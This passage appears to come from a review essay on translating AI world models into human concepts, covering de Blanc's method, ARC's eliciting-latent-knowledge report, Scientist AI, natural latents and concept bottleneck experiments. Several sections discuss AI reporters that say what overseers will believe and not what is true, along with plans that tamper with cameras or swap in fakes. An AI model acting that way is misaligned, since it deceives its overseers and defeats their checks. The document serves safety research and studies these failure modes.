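De Blanc's method keeps the goal about the world and translates it. Each state *s* of the new model gets a probability of corresponding to each state *r* of the old one. The value of a new state is then an average over the old states:

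new value of s = Σ P(r | s) × old value of r

A program finds these probabilities by searching for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that make the two models agree as closely as possible. The agent should be able to predict what an action does in one model by translating into the other, acting there and translating back. The models should also predict the same sensor readings. The program scores each disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and minimises the total without using the names of the states.

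In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. The table shows the best translation from ten runs of the search, rounded, and the effect the same translation would have on a different goal.

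| New position | Old position | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the second position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal at the right end carries over to the new model because the agent can see the ends of the corridor, which fixes the translation there. The goal of standing in the second position becomes less precise, with the new third position worth half as much as the second. This seems reasonable, since the old model doesn't determine where the extra position belongs.

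### When the structures differ

De Blanc asked only that the translation be nearly perfect when the two models have nearly the same structure, and expected their structures to be this similar because both models describe the same reality. Phlogiston theory and oxygen theory also described the same reality, but a small example shows how the method can go wrong when translating between them.

Suppose an agent wants metal, and its model has two states, metal and calx. Heating the sample in air always leaves calx, and heating it with charcoal always leaves metal. A balance shows whether the sample is heavy or light. The agent's crude phlogiston model and the new model differ only in which state is heavier. In the phlogiston model it is the metal, because metal contains phlogiston, and in the new model it is the calx.

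A person would translate metal as metal. But the method ignores names, and this translation gets every balance reading wrong. Let *a* be the probability that the new model's metal corresponds to the old model's metal. The part of the total mismatch that depends on *a* is:

−ln(1 − a) − 2 ln a

The first term comes from the balance, which favours matching the light new metal with the light old calx. The second comes from the charcoal, which turns both states into metal and so favours matching metal with metal. The sum is smallest when *a* is 2/3. A similar calculation gives a probability of 1/3 that the new calx is the old metal. So an agent that used to value metal at 1 and calx at 0 now values them at 2/3 and 1/3.

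If the agent has no charcoal, the second term disappears and the best value of *a* is 0. The calx stays at 1/3, so the agent now prefers calx and will put its metal in the furnace.

Better sensors would not help. If the agent could also see that metal is shiny, the old model would assign zero probability to a sample that is both shiny and light. Every translation would then have an infinite mismatch, and the method could not choose between them.

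De Blanc called the method ad hoc and hoped that others would improve on it. It needs too much computation for large models, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same. But the phlogiston example has only two states, so more computing power would not fix the problem there. The method treats all disagreements between the two models alike, while a person knows that the old theory was wrong about weight and that the goal was never about weight.

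### Diamonds before nuclear physics

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a website about AI alignment, describes programmers who want an AI to make as much diamond as possible, a goal that looks easy to define. The programmers know about atoms but not what atoms consist of, and they define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms.

The programmers have to find carbon in the AI's world model before they can count it. If the model can be any program that predicts the sensor readings, nobody knows where in it to look. So they impose a strict human-concept bottleneck, allowing only models that describe the universe as a collection of indivisible atoms, each with a numbered type. Carbon is type 6, so they can count diamond by counting type 6 atoms bonded to four other type 6 atoms.

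The AI then sees the results of nuclear physics experiments, which no ordinary arrangement of indivisible atoms would produce. An enormous computer built of indivisible atoms could produce them by simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the AI's camera. This is the simplest model that fits among those the programmers allow, so the AI would believe in the computer and try to make diamonds in the universe outside it. It would assign no value to real diamonds, because in its model they are only part of the simulation.

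The sensible response would be to decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and carry on. Arbital calls this "utility rebinding" and reports no known formula for it. Rebinding still leaves choices to make. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but half of it decays radioactively into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. Whether a stone made of carbon-14 should count as a diamond depends on why someone wanted diamonds. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, which facts about its brain cannot settle by themselves.

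A commenter on the article objects that the problem arises only when people write goals by hand. A system that learned from experience what "diamond" means could learn it again under the new physics. This is a good objection for modern AI systems, whose developers do not write their goals by hand. But Arbital points out that an AI may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers any new physics, so a learned concept may need to be re-identified quite often. The objection also assumes that the system learned the concept people had in mind. It might instead have learned whatever makes people say "diamond", which could include fakes that fool them.

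### The predictor and the reporter

ARC's 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, is about this difference. In its main example, a camera films a diamond in a vault with many moving parts. A network called the predictor predicts the video that would result from a plan for moving the parts, and the system searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these plans replace the diamond with a fake or put a picture in front of the camera.

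The predictor's internal activity must reflect such tampering, so the developers add a second part, the reporter, to read this activity and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train the reporter on plans so simple that people are sure of the answers.

ARC describes two reporters that such training could produce. The direct translator computes the human concept from the predictor's variables. For example, if the predictor represents what is at every point in space, the translator checks the points inside the vault for a diamond. The human simulator computes what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the predicted video.

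| Plan | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the door on a thief (training) | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Let a thief take the diamond in plain view (training) | Empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| Replace the diamond with a perfect fake (later use) | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

Both reporters get every training question right, so the developers cannot tell from the scores which one they have. If the people who supplied the answers made mistakes, the human simulator scores higher, because it reproduces the mistakes. Harder questions help only if people know the answers, and the dangerous plans are the ones people cannot follow.

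ARC notes that de Blanc's method has a similar weakness. If someone has tampered with the sensors so that everything looks normal, the old state that best reproduces the readings is the one in which everything is normal.

### Helping people catch up

The human simulator fails because people lack some of the AI's knowledge, so developers could try to teach them. ARC first considers having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the true answers. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get some of these answers wrong. But one that simulates an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of would get them right, while still missing any trick that depends on physics nobody knows.

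The next proposal is to have AI assistants do science and explain their discoveries to people, who would then label harder cases. ARC generously assumes that the assistants are honest and explain things as well as they can. Its objection is that this could take too much computation. Training adjusts a network's parameters a little at a time in whatever direction improves its predictions, whether or not the steps make sense to anybody, while science has to proceed by steps that people understand. ARC's example is a future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. An AI that could also explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more computation to train. If so, the predictor would keep acquiring concepts faster than the assistants could explain them.

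This shows only that people could fall behind. The objection also depends heavily on ARC's condition that a solution use only a little more computation than training the predictor alone. ARC imposes this condition because a developer who skipped the explanations would otherwise get ahead. If governments or companies were willing to wait, the objection would be much weaker.

People could also skip the science and adopt the best predictive model that training can find, but that model might have no concept of a diamond. Or it might keep the word and change its meaning, which ARC considers worse if nobody notices. Physicists changed the meaning of "mass" in a similar way, but they discussed the change in print. ARC still has some hope, because once people have the model, the right correspondence with everyday things might become obvious much faster than they could have discovered the model themselves.

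ARC thinks a mismatch caused by a deep change in physical theory, like past revolutions in physics, is unlikely, and that science might well keep up with training if one occurred. It worries more about a model that predicts from a tangle of correlations and rules of thumb, with nothing in it that a person would recognise as a concept. If ARC is right, phlogiston and mass are easier examples than the ones AI will produce.

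### Choosing between reporters

The training answers do not separate the two reporters, so ARC looks for another feature that training could penalise. One candidate is complexity, but penalising it should favour the direct translator only when the predictor's model is close enough to the human one. The human simulator has to contain a model of how people think, while the translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. That dictionary gets longer as the predictor's model moves further from the human one, but the model of how people think stays the same size, so with a large enough predictor the simulator becomes the simpler of the two.

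Penalising slow answers creates a subtler problem, because it can reward a reporter for saying what people will believe instead of what is true. Suppose a robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera has been tampered with, the reporter can already tell what people will believe, but it needs longer to work out whether the diamond will disappear.

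For practical use, ARC recommends training many reporters with different penalties and distrusting a plan if even one of them flags it. This is sensible because one honest reporter would be enough. In 2021, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists for the worst case.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states part of the difficulty as a theorem. It defines an answer as honest if the system considers it the most probable one, given its own model and what it observes. In the paper's setting, training rewards answers that an evaluator judges correct. If the evaluator makes mistakes that a system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will reproduce them. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that simulates the evaluator.

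Their example is a program that checks computer code. Engineers label simple pieces of code, and every label is correct. The program might learn to recognise either correct code, or code that an engineer would call correct. Its verdict would depend on which it had learned if someone hid a bug too subtle for an engineer to notice.

Friedl and colleagues assume that the people and the AI share the same variables, so there is no ontology mismatch. Teaching people every concept an AI uses would therefore not guarantee honest reports. A mismatch would also make it unclear what an honest answer is when the question is about something absent from the system's model, a problem they leave open. The theorem applies only to training that is indifferent between equally capable systems, so developers might escape it by examining the systems' internal activity and preferring one kind of system. The theorem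 also doesn't establish how often the bad outcome would occur.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives a more hopeful result for a simpler case, in which a linear formula turns the features in an AI's model into the features people use. Ambiguity about what people value then disappears if the behaviour they understand is varied enough. For example, let *x* be 1 if the camera shows a diamond, and let *y* be 1 if that diamond is only a picture stuck over the lens. A real diamond is in view when *x* − *y* is 1. If *y* is 0 in every training case, the labels fit *x* as well as *x* − *y*. A single correctly labelled case with a picture of a diamond over the lens rules out *x*.

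Training cases need to vary in the features that matter, and adding more cases will not make up for a lack of variety. But somebody has to recognise the picture to label that case correctly. A real translation may also be nonlinear, and a large model may have features that nobody thought to vary.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use what a language model has already learned about the quality of oversight. During training, the method tells the model how good the oversight is, across a range of levels. In use, it asks for the behaviour that suits an ideal evaluator. This is attractive because no ideal evaluator has to exist, but the model has to extrapolate from the evaluators it has seen, and it might behave as if the ideal evaluator were a very attentive person who can still be fooled.

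### Does translation require knowing our values?

Some critics doubt that fully automatic translation is possible even in principle. Suppose a method trained on questions people have answered never says "yes" when the truth is "no", and can always answer at least one new question. People could add its new answers to the training set and run it again. Repeating this would eventually answer every question, including ones for which people would first have to decide how to extend their concepts.

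A surgical robot might propose to turn a pet dog into its mirror image, molecule by molecule. Every organ would work, but the dog would starve because its body could not use ordinary food. The reporter would have to decide whether to call the dog healthy. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, would be as good as the original. To treat the two cases differently, the method would need information about what people want from dogs and from diamonds, but its training set contained only plain questions of fact. Either no such method exists, or its information about human values came from a source that nobody has explained.

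The argument is not a proof, and there are good replies to it. Repeating the process cannot create information that was not in the original answers, so it may stop. The guarantee is also unrealistic. If each round were 99% reliable and the errors were independent, the chance of completing a hundred rounds without a mistake would be about 37%. A reporter could also be allowed to answer "unclear". Critics respond that knowing when to say "unclear" also requires knowing what people care about, as the mirror-image dog illustrates.

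ARC avoids most of this by seeking right answers only to questions that people already understand, and only in cases that are not borderline. It thinks this may be enough for safety, because if it is debatable whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. Whether the dog will be able to eat is a factual question with a clear answer, but somebody has to think of asking it.

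ARC also discusses an AI that knows about viruses and answers questions from people who believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because something real lies behind the pattern people call miasma. If a poisoner instead used the guest list to poison each of them separately, the AI should say there was no miasma. Kitcher's reading of "dephlogisticated air" works in much the same way. These answers help people decide whether to avoid the next party, but don't teach them what a virus is. ARC accepts this and would even let an AI attribute events beyond human understanding to chance.

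### Readable models from the start

Translation would be unnecessary if developers built the world model in terms that people can read. De Blanc noted that programmers who specify a goal by hand need an ontology they understand. Two prominent safety proposals depend on something similar.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes systems with three parts: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the model. If the specification forbids poisoning people, someone must be able to identify which states of the model contain poisoned people. The model can leave out a great deal, since the detail it needs depends on the specification and on where people will use the AI. But it must cover every effect that is relevant to the specification, overestimating the danger if necessary.

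*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI. One part generates theories about the causes of what it observes, and another uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. The system has no goals of its own. It expresses its theories as logical statements in a natural or formal language, so that people can ask how it reached an answer and question each step.

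Logical statements also make probabilities easier to interpret. If a conclusion depends on three claims, each 90% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. A language model's probabilities are harder to interpret because it assigns them to words. It might divide its probability between "the diamond is gone" and "someone took the diamond", although both report the same event. Bengio and colleagues also treat the truth as a hidden cause of what people write, and separate the probability that someone would say a thing from the probability that it is true. This is the difference between the human simulator and the direct translator.

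This design aims for honest answers but may not produce them. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems without goals, such as Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues plan to train the long-term version from scratch to match the correct probabilities, which might avoid rewarding answers just because an evaluator believes them. They would still need a way to check that the variable labelled "true" tracks the truth when people are mistaken.

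The main objection to readable models is that they may be less capable. ARC grants that people could avoid the risk by not building systems whose plans they cannot understand. But if such systems work much better, someone will have a strong incentive to build them anyway. For example, few people who need the shape of a protein would give up AlphaFold for a weaker program they could understand.

How much capability developers would lose depends on how rich the readable language is, but Arbital's diamond example shows that a richer language can also allow explanations that people can't understand. A language that can describe only familiar things cannot express new physics. One that can describe any computation can, but it can also describe a computer running a program that nobody understands, so people could read every symbol without understanding the explanation as a whole. Arbital suggests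 looking for a language in which the most natural description of the world already contains categories such as diamond, but says this might fail if the best description is a simulation of something else.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes a compromise in which an agent would learn a predictive model from experience while building a symbolic summary of it for people to verify. Researchers can already measure how far some summaries of this kind depart from the models they summarise, which is an advantage over simply declaring a list of concepts adequate. But, as with tests of caloric, these measurements cover only the conditions tested.

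Proponents can also reply that a readable system does not have to replace the strongest AI. Bengio and colleagues want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the probability of harm is too high. If the safety rule is ambiguous, the guardrail would consider every plausible reading and block the action if it is too likely to violate any of them. That is a reasonable way to handle a concept that a new theory has split, though it will sometimes block harmless actions.

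Bengio and colleagues require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so that the other AI cannot easily get around it, even though the guardrail needs to understand only harms and not everything else the other AI knows. If readable models are less capable, they will be least reliable as guardrails against the systems that most need one. In the short term, Bengio and colleagues would build the guardrail by further training an existing frontier model to generate explanations. That would give it the capability it needs, but nobody designed such a model's world model to be readable.

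## Theory: will capable AI share human concepts?

Translating between an AI's world model and a human one would be much easier if capable AI systems came to use human concepts without being required to. A human-concept bottleneck would then barely constrain the system, because it would permit the concepts the system already used. Some researchers expect this, since people and machines have to predict the same world. Others expect machines to stop using human concepts as their predictions improve.

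People on both sides tend to conflate the claims that an AI's concepts are shared, learnable and short. A concept is shared if a person and the AI both already use it. It is learnable if the person could be taught it, as modern readers learn "phlogiston". It is short if someone can state it briefly in words the person knows. A rule with ten thousand exceptions may contain only familiar words and still be useless to someone who has a minute to apply it. Confining an AI to a fixed list of approved concepts is harmless only if its concepts are shared. An AI that may teach its readers new terms needs learnable concepts, and an overseer with ten minutes to approve a plan needs short ones.

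### Natural latents

The natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, is the claim that the structure of the world leads very different minds to certain shared concepts. The way children learn language is some evidence for it. A baby can learn a word from a handful of examples. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) argues that the baby must therefore have largely worked out the possible meanings before hearing the word.

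Wentworth and Lorell ask when one agent can be sure of finding its concept in another agent's model. Suppose a person and an AI make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables, which statisticians call latents. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

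Mediation means that for someone who knows Λ, learning X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Redundancy means that someone could work out Λ from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas is an example. Take two distant chunks of a gas that is equally likely to be cold or hot. Real chunks have an astronomical number of detailed states, but suppose that each has only four: A and B when the gas is cold, and C and D when it is hot. At a given temperature, each chunk is equally likely to be in either of its two possible states, independently of the other chunk. The state of either chunk reveals whether the gas is cold or hot, so temperature is redundant. The chunks are also correlated. The chance of finding the first in C and the second in D is 1/8, but it would be 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 if they were independent. If the gas is known to be hot, the chance is 1/4, which equals 1/2 × 1/2,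 as independence requires. Temperature accounts for the whole correlation, so it also mediates.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if the person's latent is natural, any AI latent that also accounts for everything that links X₁ and X₂ must determine it. For example, an AI might track the exact state of the first chunk instead of having a variable for temperature. That state predicts the second chunk just as well, and anyone can read the temperature off it, because A and B mean cold and C and D mean hot. Redundancy is necessary because the AI might use either chunk as its latent. The person can be sure of recovering a concept only if each chunk determines it.

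The theorem allows for small errors. In a worked example, someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The same side usually wins both batches, except when the coin is almost fair. Seeing only the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the winner of the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. So anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winner.

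Many correlations have no natural latent behind them. Tall fathers tend to have tall sons, but a father of almost any height can have a son of almost any height. So no quantity both explains the correlation and can be worked out exactly from either height alone. Two statisticians could explain the correlation equally well with different latents, and neither could count on finding theirs in the other's model.

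Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use natural latents to check which of their concepts will survive a change of theory, as temperature survived the abandonment of caloric theory. But the guarantee covers only matters on which the old and new theories make the same predictions. It doesn't cover weights in the case of phlogiston, for example, because phlogiston chemists were wrong about them. This seems the most serious limit on applying the theorem to AI, because people most want an AI's help where it predicts better than they do, and the assumption of equal predictions fails in those cases.

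The theorem also doesn't limit how long the translation can be. Calculating a gas's temperature from the speeds of its molecules takes only an average, but the guarantee would still hold if the calculation took a million pages.

### Do large models grow alike?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as neural networks improve, their representations (the lists of numbers they compute for inputs) converge on a common model of reality, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. The researchers took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they listed the ten others that a vision model represents most similarly, and they did the same for each caption with a language model. The proportion of items that appeared on both lists was higher for more capable language models.

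Even so, the overlap was modest. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one pair of models, which means their lists of ten neighbours shared 1.35 items on average, compared with about 0.1 by chance. The score fell to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million items. In a collection that large, a vision model might match a picture of a car with cars in the same pose, while a language model matches the caption with cars of the same make.

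Overlap should fall somewhat in a larger collection, because the ten nearest items out of 15 million are much closer than the ten nearest out of 1,024, which makes the test stricter. When Koepke and colleagues lengthened the lists of nearest items in proportion to the collection, the overlap between pictures and text held steady. But pairs of models that worked on the same kind of data kept their overlap even with short lists, so a stricter test does not have to produce a collapse. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the detail within them differently. They also found that the improvement in overlap that comes with greater language ability levels off in recent models.

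Other scores compare the similarities among all the items at once. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that these scores rise with a network's size even when the data are unrelated. Larger networks compute more numbers for each item and have more layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions, measured the score that arose by chance, and rescaled the real score accordingly. After this correction, the correlation between one such score and language ability across 204 pairs of models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They infer that models are becoming more alike in which items they place near each other, but not in how far apart they place them.

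*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods. It links all the items into a single tree of the shortest possible total length, and finds that the trees of better models share more links. However, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) calculates that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree adds little to the neighbour score. It also finds that the correction for size can remove a trend by itself. In one family of language models, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 into one of −0.85. With fixed layers instead of the best match, the corrected score still rose with the size of the language model. Whether models converge in their overall geometry is therefore still open.

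These results are encouraging for a bottleneck that uses words such as "car", but less so for one that needs finer distinctions, which expert systems are often built to make. They also compare AI models with each other, and the models may be similar partly because they learned from photographs that people chose to take and captions that people wrote.

Models of atoms and molecules depend less on human descriptions. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 of them, some of which take in chemical formulas written as text and others the positions of atoms in space. As models got better at predicting the energy of a material, their representations became more like those of the best model. This is good evidence that the world leads different models to learn similar representations, although the structure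 they share need not match any concept that chemists have. But on structures very unlike the training data, nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information, so models can also agree because they are all missing the same thing. Agreement on one vocabulary today also wouldn't show that it is the final one, since chemists once broadly agreed on phlogiston and physicists on Newton's concept of mass.

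### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment, has described AI thought as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth traces most of their disagreement about AI to this position. If human concepts cannot be faithfully translated into an AI's ontology, developers cannot give the AI a human goal or even a reliable instruction. Wentworth thinks near-certain catastrophe would then be a reasonable forecast, but gives Yudkowsky only a 10–20% chance of being right about the concepts.

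Wentworth adds that the main worry is that a translation might exist but be very long in the AI's internal language, so developers would have to aim very precisely to instil it. If specifying "person" takes 20 yes-or-no choices, developers must pick out one concept from about a million. If it takes 200, they must pick from about 10⁶⁰. These large numbers don't by themselves make the task hopeless, because each yes-or-no label in the training data can settle up to one choice, provided that the labelled examples vary in the features that matter.

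A reply beneath the post, evidently by Yudkowsky, is more moderate than the quotation. He writes that an AI may well have a recognisable concept of an electron, because electrons are part of the world it has to predict. He expects larger differences in concepts about what one can do with things, and the largest in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, an AI that experiences nothing like effort might have no category for "easy to understand". He considers human values heavily reflective too.

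Another commenter points out that people are also part of the world, so an AI that predicts what they will do has a use for a model of what they value. This seems right, especially for language models, which could hardly predict what a teacher will write without some idea of what pupils find easy. But as the commenter grants, the AI's own goals need not have anything to do with the concept, even if it is somewhere in the system.

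*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* instead separates perceptual concepts from theoretical ones. It expects perceptual concepts such as "dog" to stay shared, because the features people use may be the best way to tell dogs from other things. It expects theoretical concepts to diverge, because people have replaced their physics since the ancient Greeks but kept their concept of a dog. The two views are compatible if an AI keeps the concept of an electron and adds concepts that physicists have never thought of. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) offers some support for the point about perception. It reports that language models match people more closely on concrete and typical items, and less closely on words with several meanings.

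### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, has conjectured that as models become more capable, their concepts get clearer before they get stranger. Evan Hubinger described the idea in 2019 in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, warning that this was his own interpretation. Very simple models are easy to understand because a person can see how much weight each input has. Somewhat larger models are confusing because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. Concepts become crisper with more capacity, and Olah had found the vision network InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. The conjecture is that around human level, concepts stay crisp but become "quite alien".

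Researchers have since tested parts of this curve. Comparing two networks gives only weak evidence for the rising part, particularly if the researcher looks only at a few striking features. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports a pilot study in which people judged 80 neurons of a vision model. The study found that judging many neurons briefly gives a better estimate for the whole model than judging a few thoroughly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that four measures of interpretability improved as computing power grew a thousandfold. But the developers had designed those models to be interpretable, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models also become more interpretable with more computing power.

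The evidence for a turn at human level is mixed. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that vision networks used to resemble primate vision more closely as they improved, but that on three benchmarks this resemblance is levelling off or declining as the networks reach human or superhuman accuracy. This fits Olah's curve and counts somewhat against the view that perceptual concepts will stay shared. But *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) finds that more accurate vision models are more like one another and more like the human visual cortex, as measured by brain scans. Both findings could be true if the scans mainly pick up broad categories. A network that resembles a brain may also still be hard to understand.

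*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) looks for human chess concepts in the successive layers of a network that plays above human level. Detection accuracy was around 80–85% in the early layers and typically 50–65% by layer 15. The paper interprets this as a shift from human-like to alien thinking. That goes too far, because the later layers may just have discarded information that was no longer needed to choose a move. The experiment also doesn't directly test Olah's curve, which is about networks of increasing ability, because it compares layers within one network.

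The claim that the later concepts are both crisp and alien remains largely untested. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out that many features extracted from language models resist description, and that finding some clear ones does not show that most are clear. A feature that resists description could be alien or merely muddled. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that researchers can locate a representation and establish its effects even when no human category describes it. The claim could therefore be tested by checking whether independently trained models develop the same unnamed feature, and whether changing it alters their answers in a regular way. If so, the feature is probably a real concept, and the convergence would be evidence that the models share something people lack.

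### How many alien concepts matter?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define alien concepts with sets. If C_M is the set of concepts that a machine understands and C_H the set that a person understands, the alien concepts C_A are the untranslatable part of C_M \ C_H, the concepts that only the machine understands:

C_A ⊂ C_M \ C_H

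Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that general AI systems built from neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. Under the strong form of the conjecture, which they call the Strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism, people can understand everything important to such a system's behaviour, given enough time, good explanations and memory aids. Under the weak form, people can understand most of it. They offer no argument that either form is true, but present the weak form as a necessary assumption for research on the insides of neural networks.

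They suggest by analogy that, just as any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, perhaps any mind above some threshold can understand the explanations in any other such mind. But simulating is easier than understanding. With enough paper and time, a person could do all the arithmetic in a language model by hand and arrive at its answer without learning why the answer was right.

The definition also blurs Kuhn's distinction between translating a concept and learning it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts both untranslatable and incomprehensible, but "phlogiston" is untranslatable and can still be understood.

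Even if the weak form is true today, it might not stay true, and Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen. It also matters which behaviour falls outside "most". Understanding the concepts behind 99% of a weather model's forecasts would largely satisfy a scientist, but an overseer who understood 99% of an AI's plans might still approve one from the remaining 1% that tampers with the cameras.

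## Experiments: accuracy lost to missing concepts

Researchers can measure how much accuracy a model loses to a bottleneck by training two models for the same task and confining only one of them to a list of human concepts. If the confined model makes more mistakes, the difference is a rough estimate of how much useful knowledge the list leaves out. The estimate can be too high if the confined model also fails to detect concepts that are on the list, or too low if leakage makes up for some of the loss.

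### How a concept bottleneck model works

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, credit Koh's team with showing that developers can convert any neural network classifier into such a model. One of the team's models graded the damage in knee X-rays from signs that doctors look for, such as bone spurs. Another task, identifying birds in photographs, has become the standard test. It uses 11,788 photographs of 200 species, labeled with features such as bill shape.

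The model works in two steps. A network looks for each listed concept in the photograph and estimates the probability that it is present. A second and usually much simpler part receives only these estimates and works out the species. Suppose that the model has to tell terns from gulls. It puts the probability of a forked tail at 0.9 and of a hooked bill at 0.2, and has learned a weight of 3 for the tail and −2 for the bill:

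score = 3 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.2 = 2.3

The standard conversion turns a score of 2.3 into a 91% probability that the bird is a tern. If a birdwatcher sees that the tail is not forked, they can intervene by setting that entry to 0. The score then falls to −0.4 and the probability to 40%, so the model now predicts "gull".

Developers can train the two parts separately, or train them together to minimise a combined error:

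total error = species error + λ × concept error

The number λ sets how much weight training gives to estimating the concepts accurately. If λ is small, training can distort the concept estimates in whatever way helps predict the species.

### What a complete list requires

A bottleneck blocks nothing useful if its list of concepts is complete. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states the condition as:

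I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0

Here Y is the species, X is the photograph, and C is the true value of every listed concept. The letter I stands for mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Under this condition, someone who already knows the values of all these concepts would learn almost nothing more about the species from the photograph.

For example, suppose a collection of white-backed birds is half gulls and half terns, and only the terns have forked tails. If the list contains only "white back", the photograph still supplies one bit of information about whether the bird is a gull or a tern, the equivalent of answering one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Adding "forked tail" to the list reduces this to zero.

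Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real concept lists are usually incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a later task will need. For example, a list of animal features that omits scales makes reptiles hard to identify.

Whether a list is complete also depends on how people apply the labels. For the bird photographs, annotators originally recorded 312 features per photograph. Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the same labels, decided by majority vote, and dropped features that were typical of too few species, which left 112. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, point out that each species then has a unique set of labels, so a lookup table can identify the species from them. The list is complete only because the labels identify the species rather than describe the particular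 photograph. A bird may be labelled as having red legs even when its legs are out of the picture.

Saralajew and colleagues also tried the original labels, which describe what an annotator saw in each photograph. Programs given these labels for the same 112 concepts identified the species at most 37.5% of the time, while guessing would succeed 0.5% of the time. Yet bottleneck models commonly score above 70% on these birds, even though they must estimate the concepts from the photographs.

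A model can legitimately exceed 37.5%, because only one annotator labelled each photograph, sometimes wrongly, and yes-or-no labels discard shades of difference that a network can use. But such a large excess suggests that leakage accounts for part of the accuracy. If a bottleneck model nearly matches an unconstrained one on this test, that is therefore weak evidence that the 112 concepts suffice.

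### Leaving out a concept on purpose

An experimenter who invents the task knows which concepts matter. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) drew cartoon robots of two types, "Glorps" and "Drents", which differ in body parts such as the head, knees and feet. An unconstrained network classified 88% of the robots correctly.

One bottleneck model used all seven concepts in the rule that decides a robot's type. Another used the concepts that annotators would have listed after seeing only some of the robots. These included six specific foot shapes, but not whether the feet were pointed or flat. In the test, 40% of the robots had one of four new foot shapes, so all six foot concepts were "no" for them.

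| Corrections to the concepts | Complete list | Incomplete list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 77.6% |
| At most one per robot, always right | 91.8% | 83.5% |
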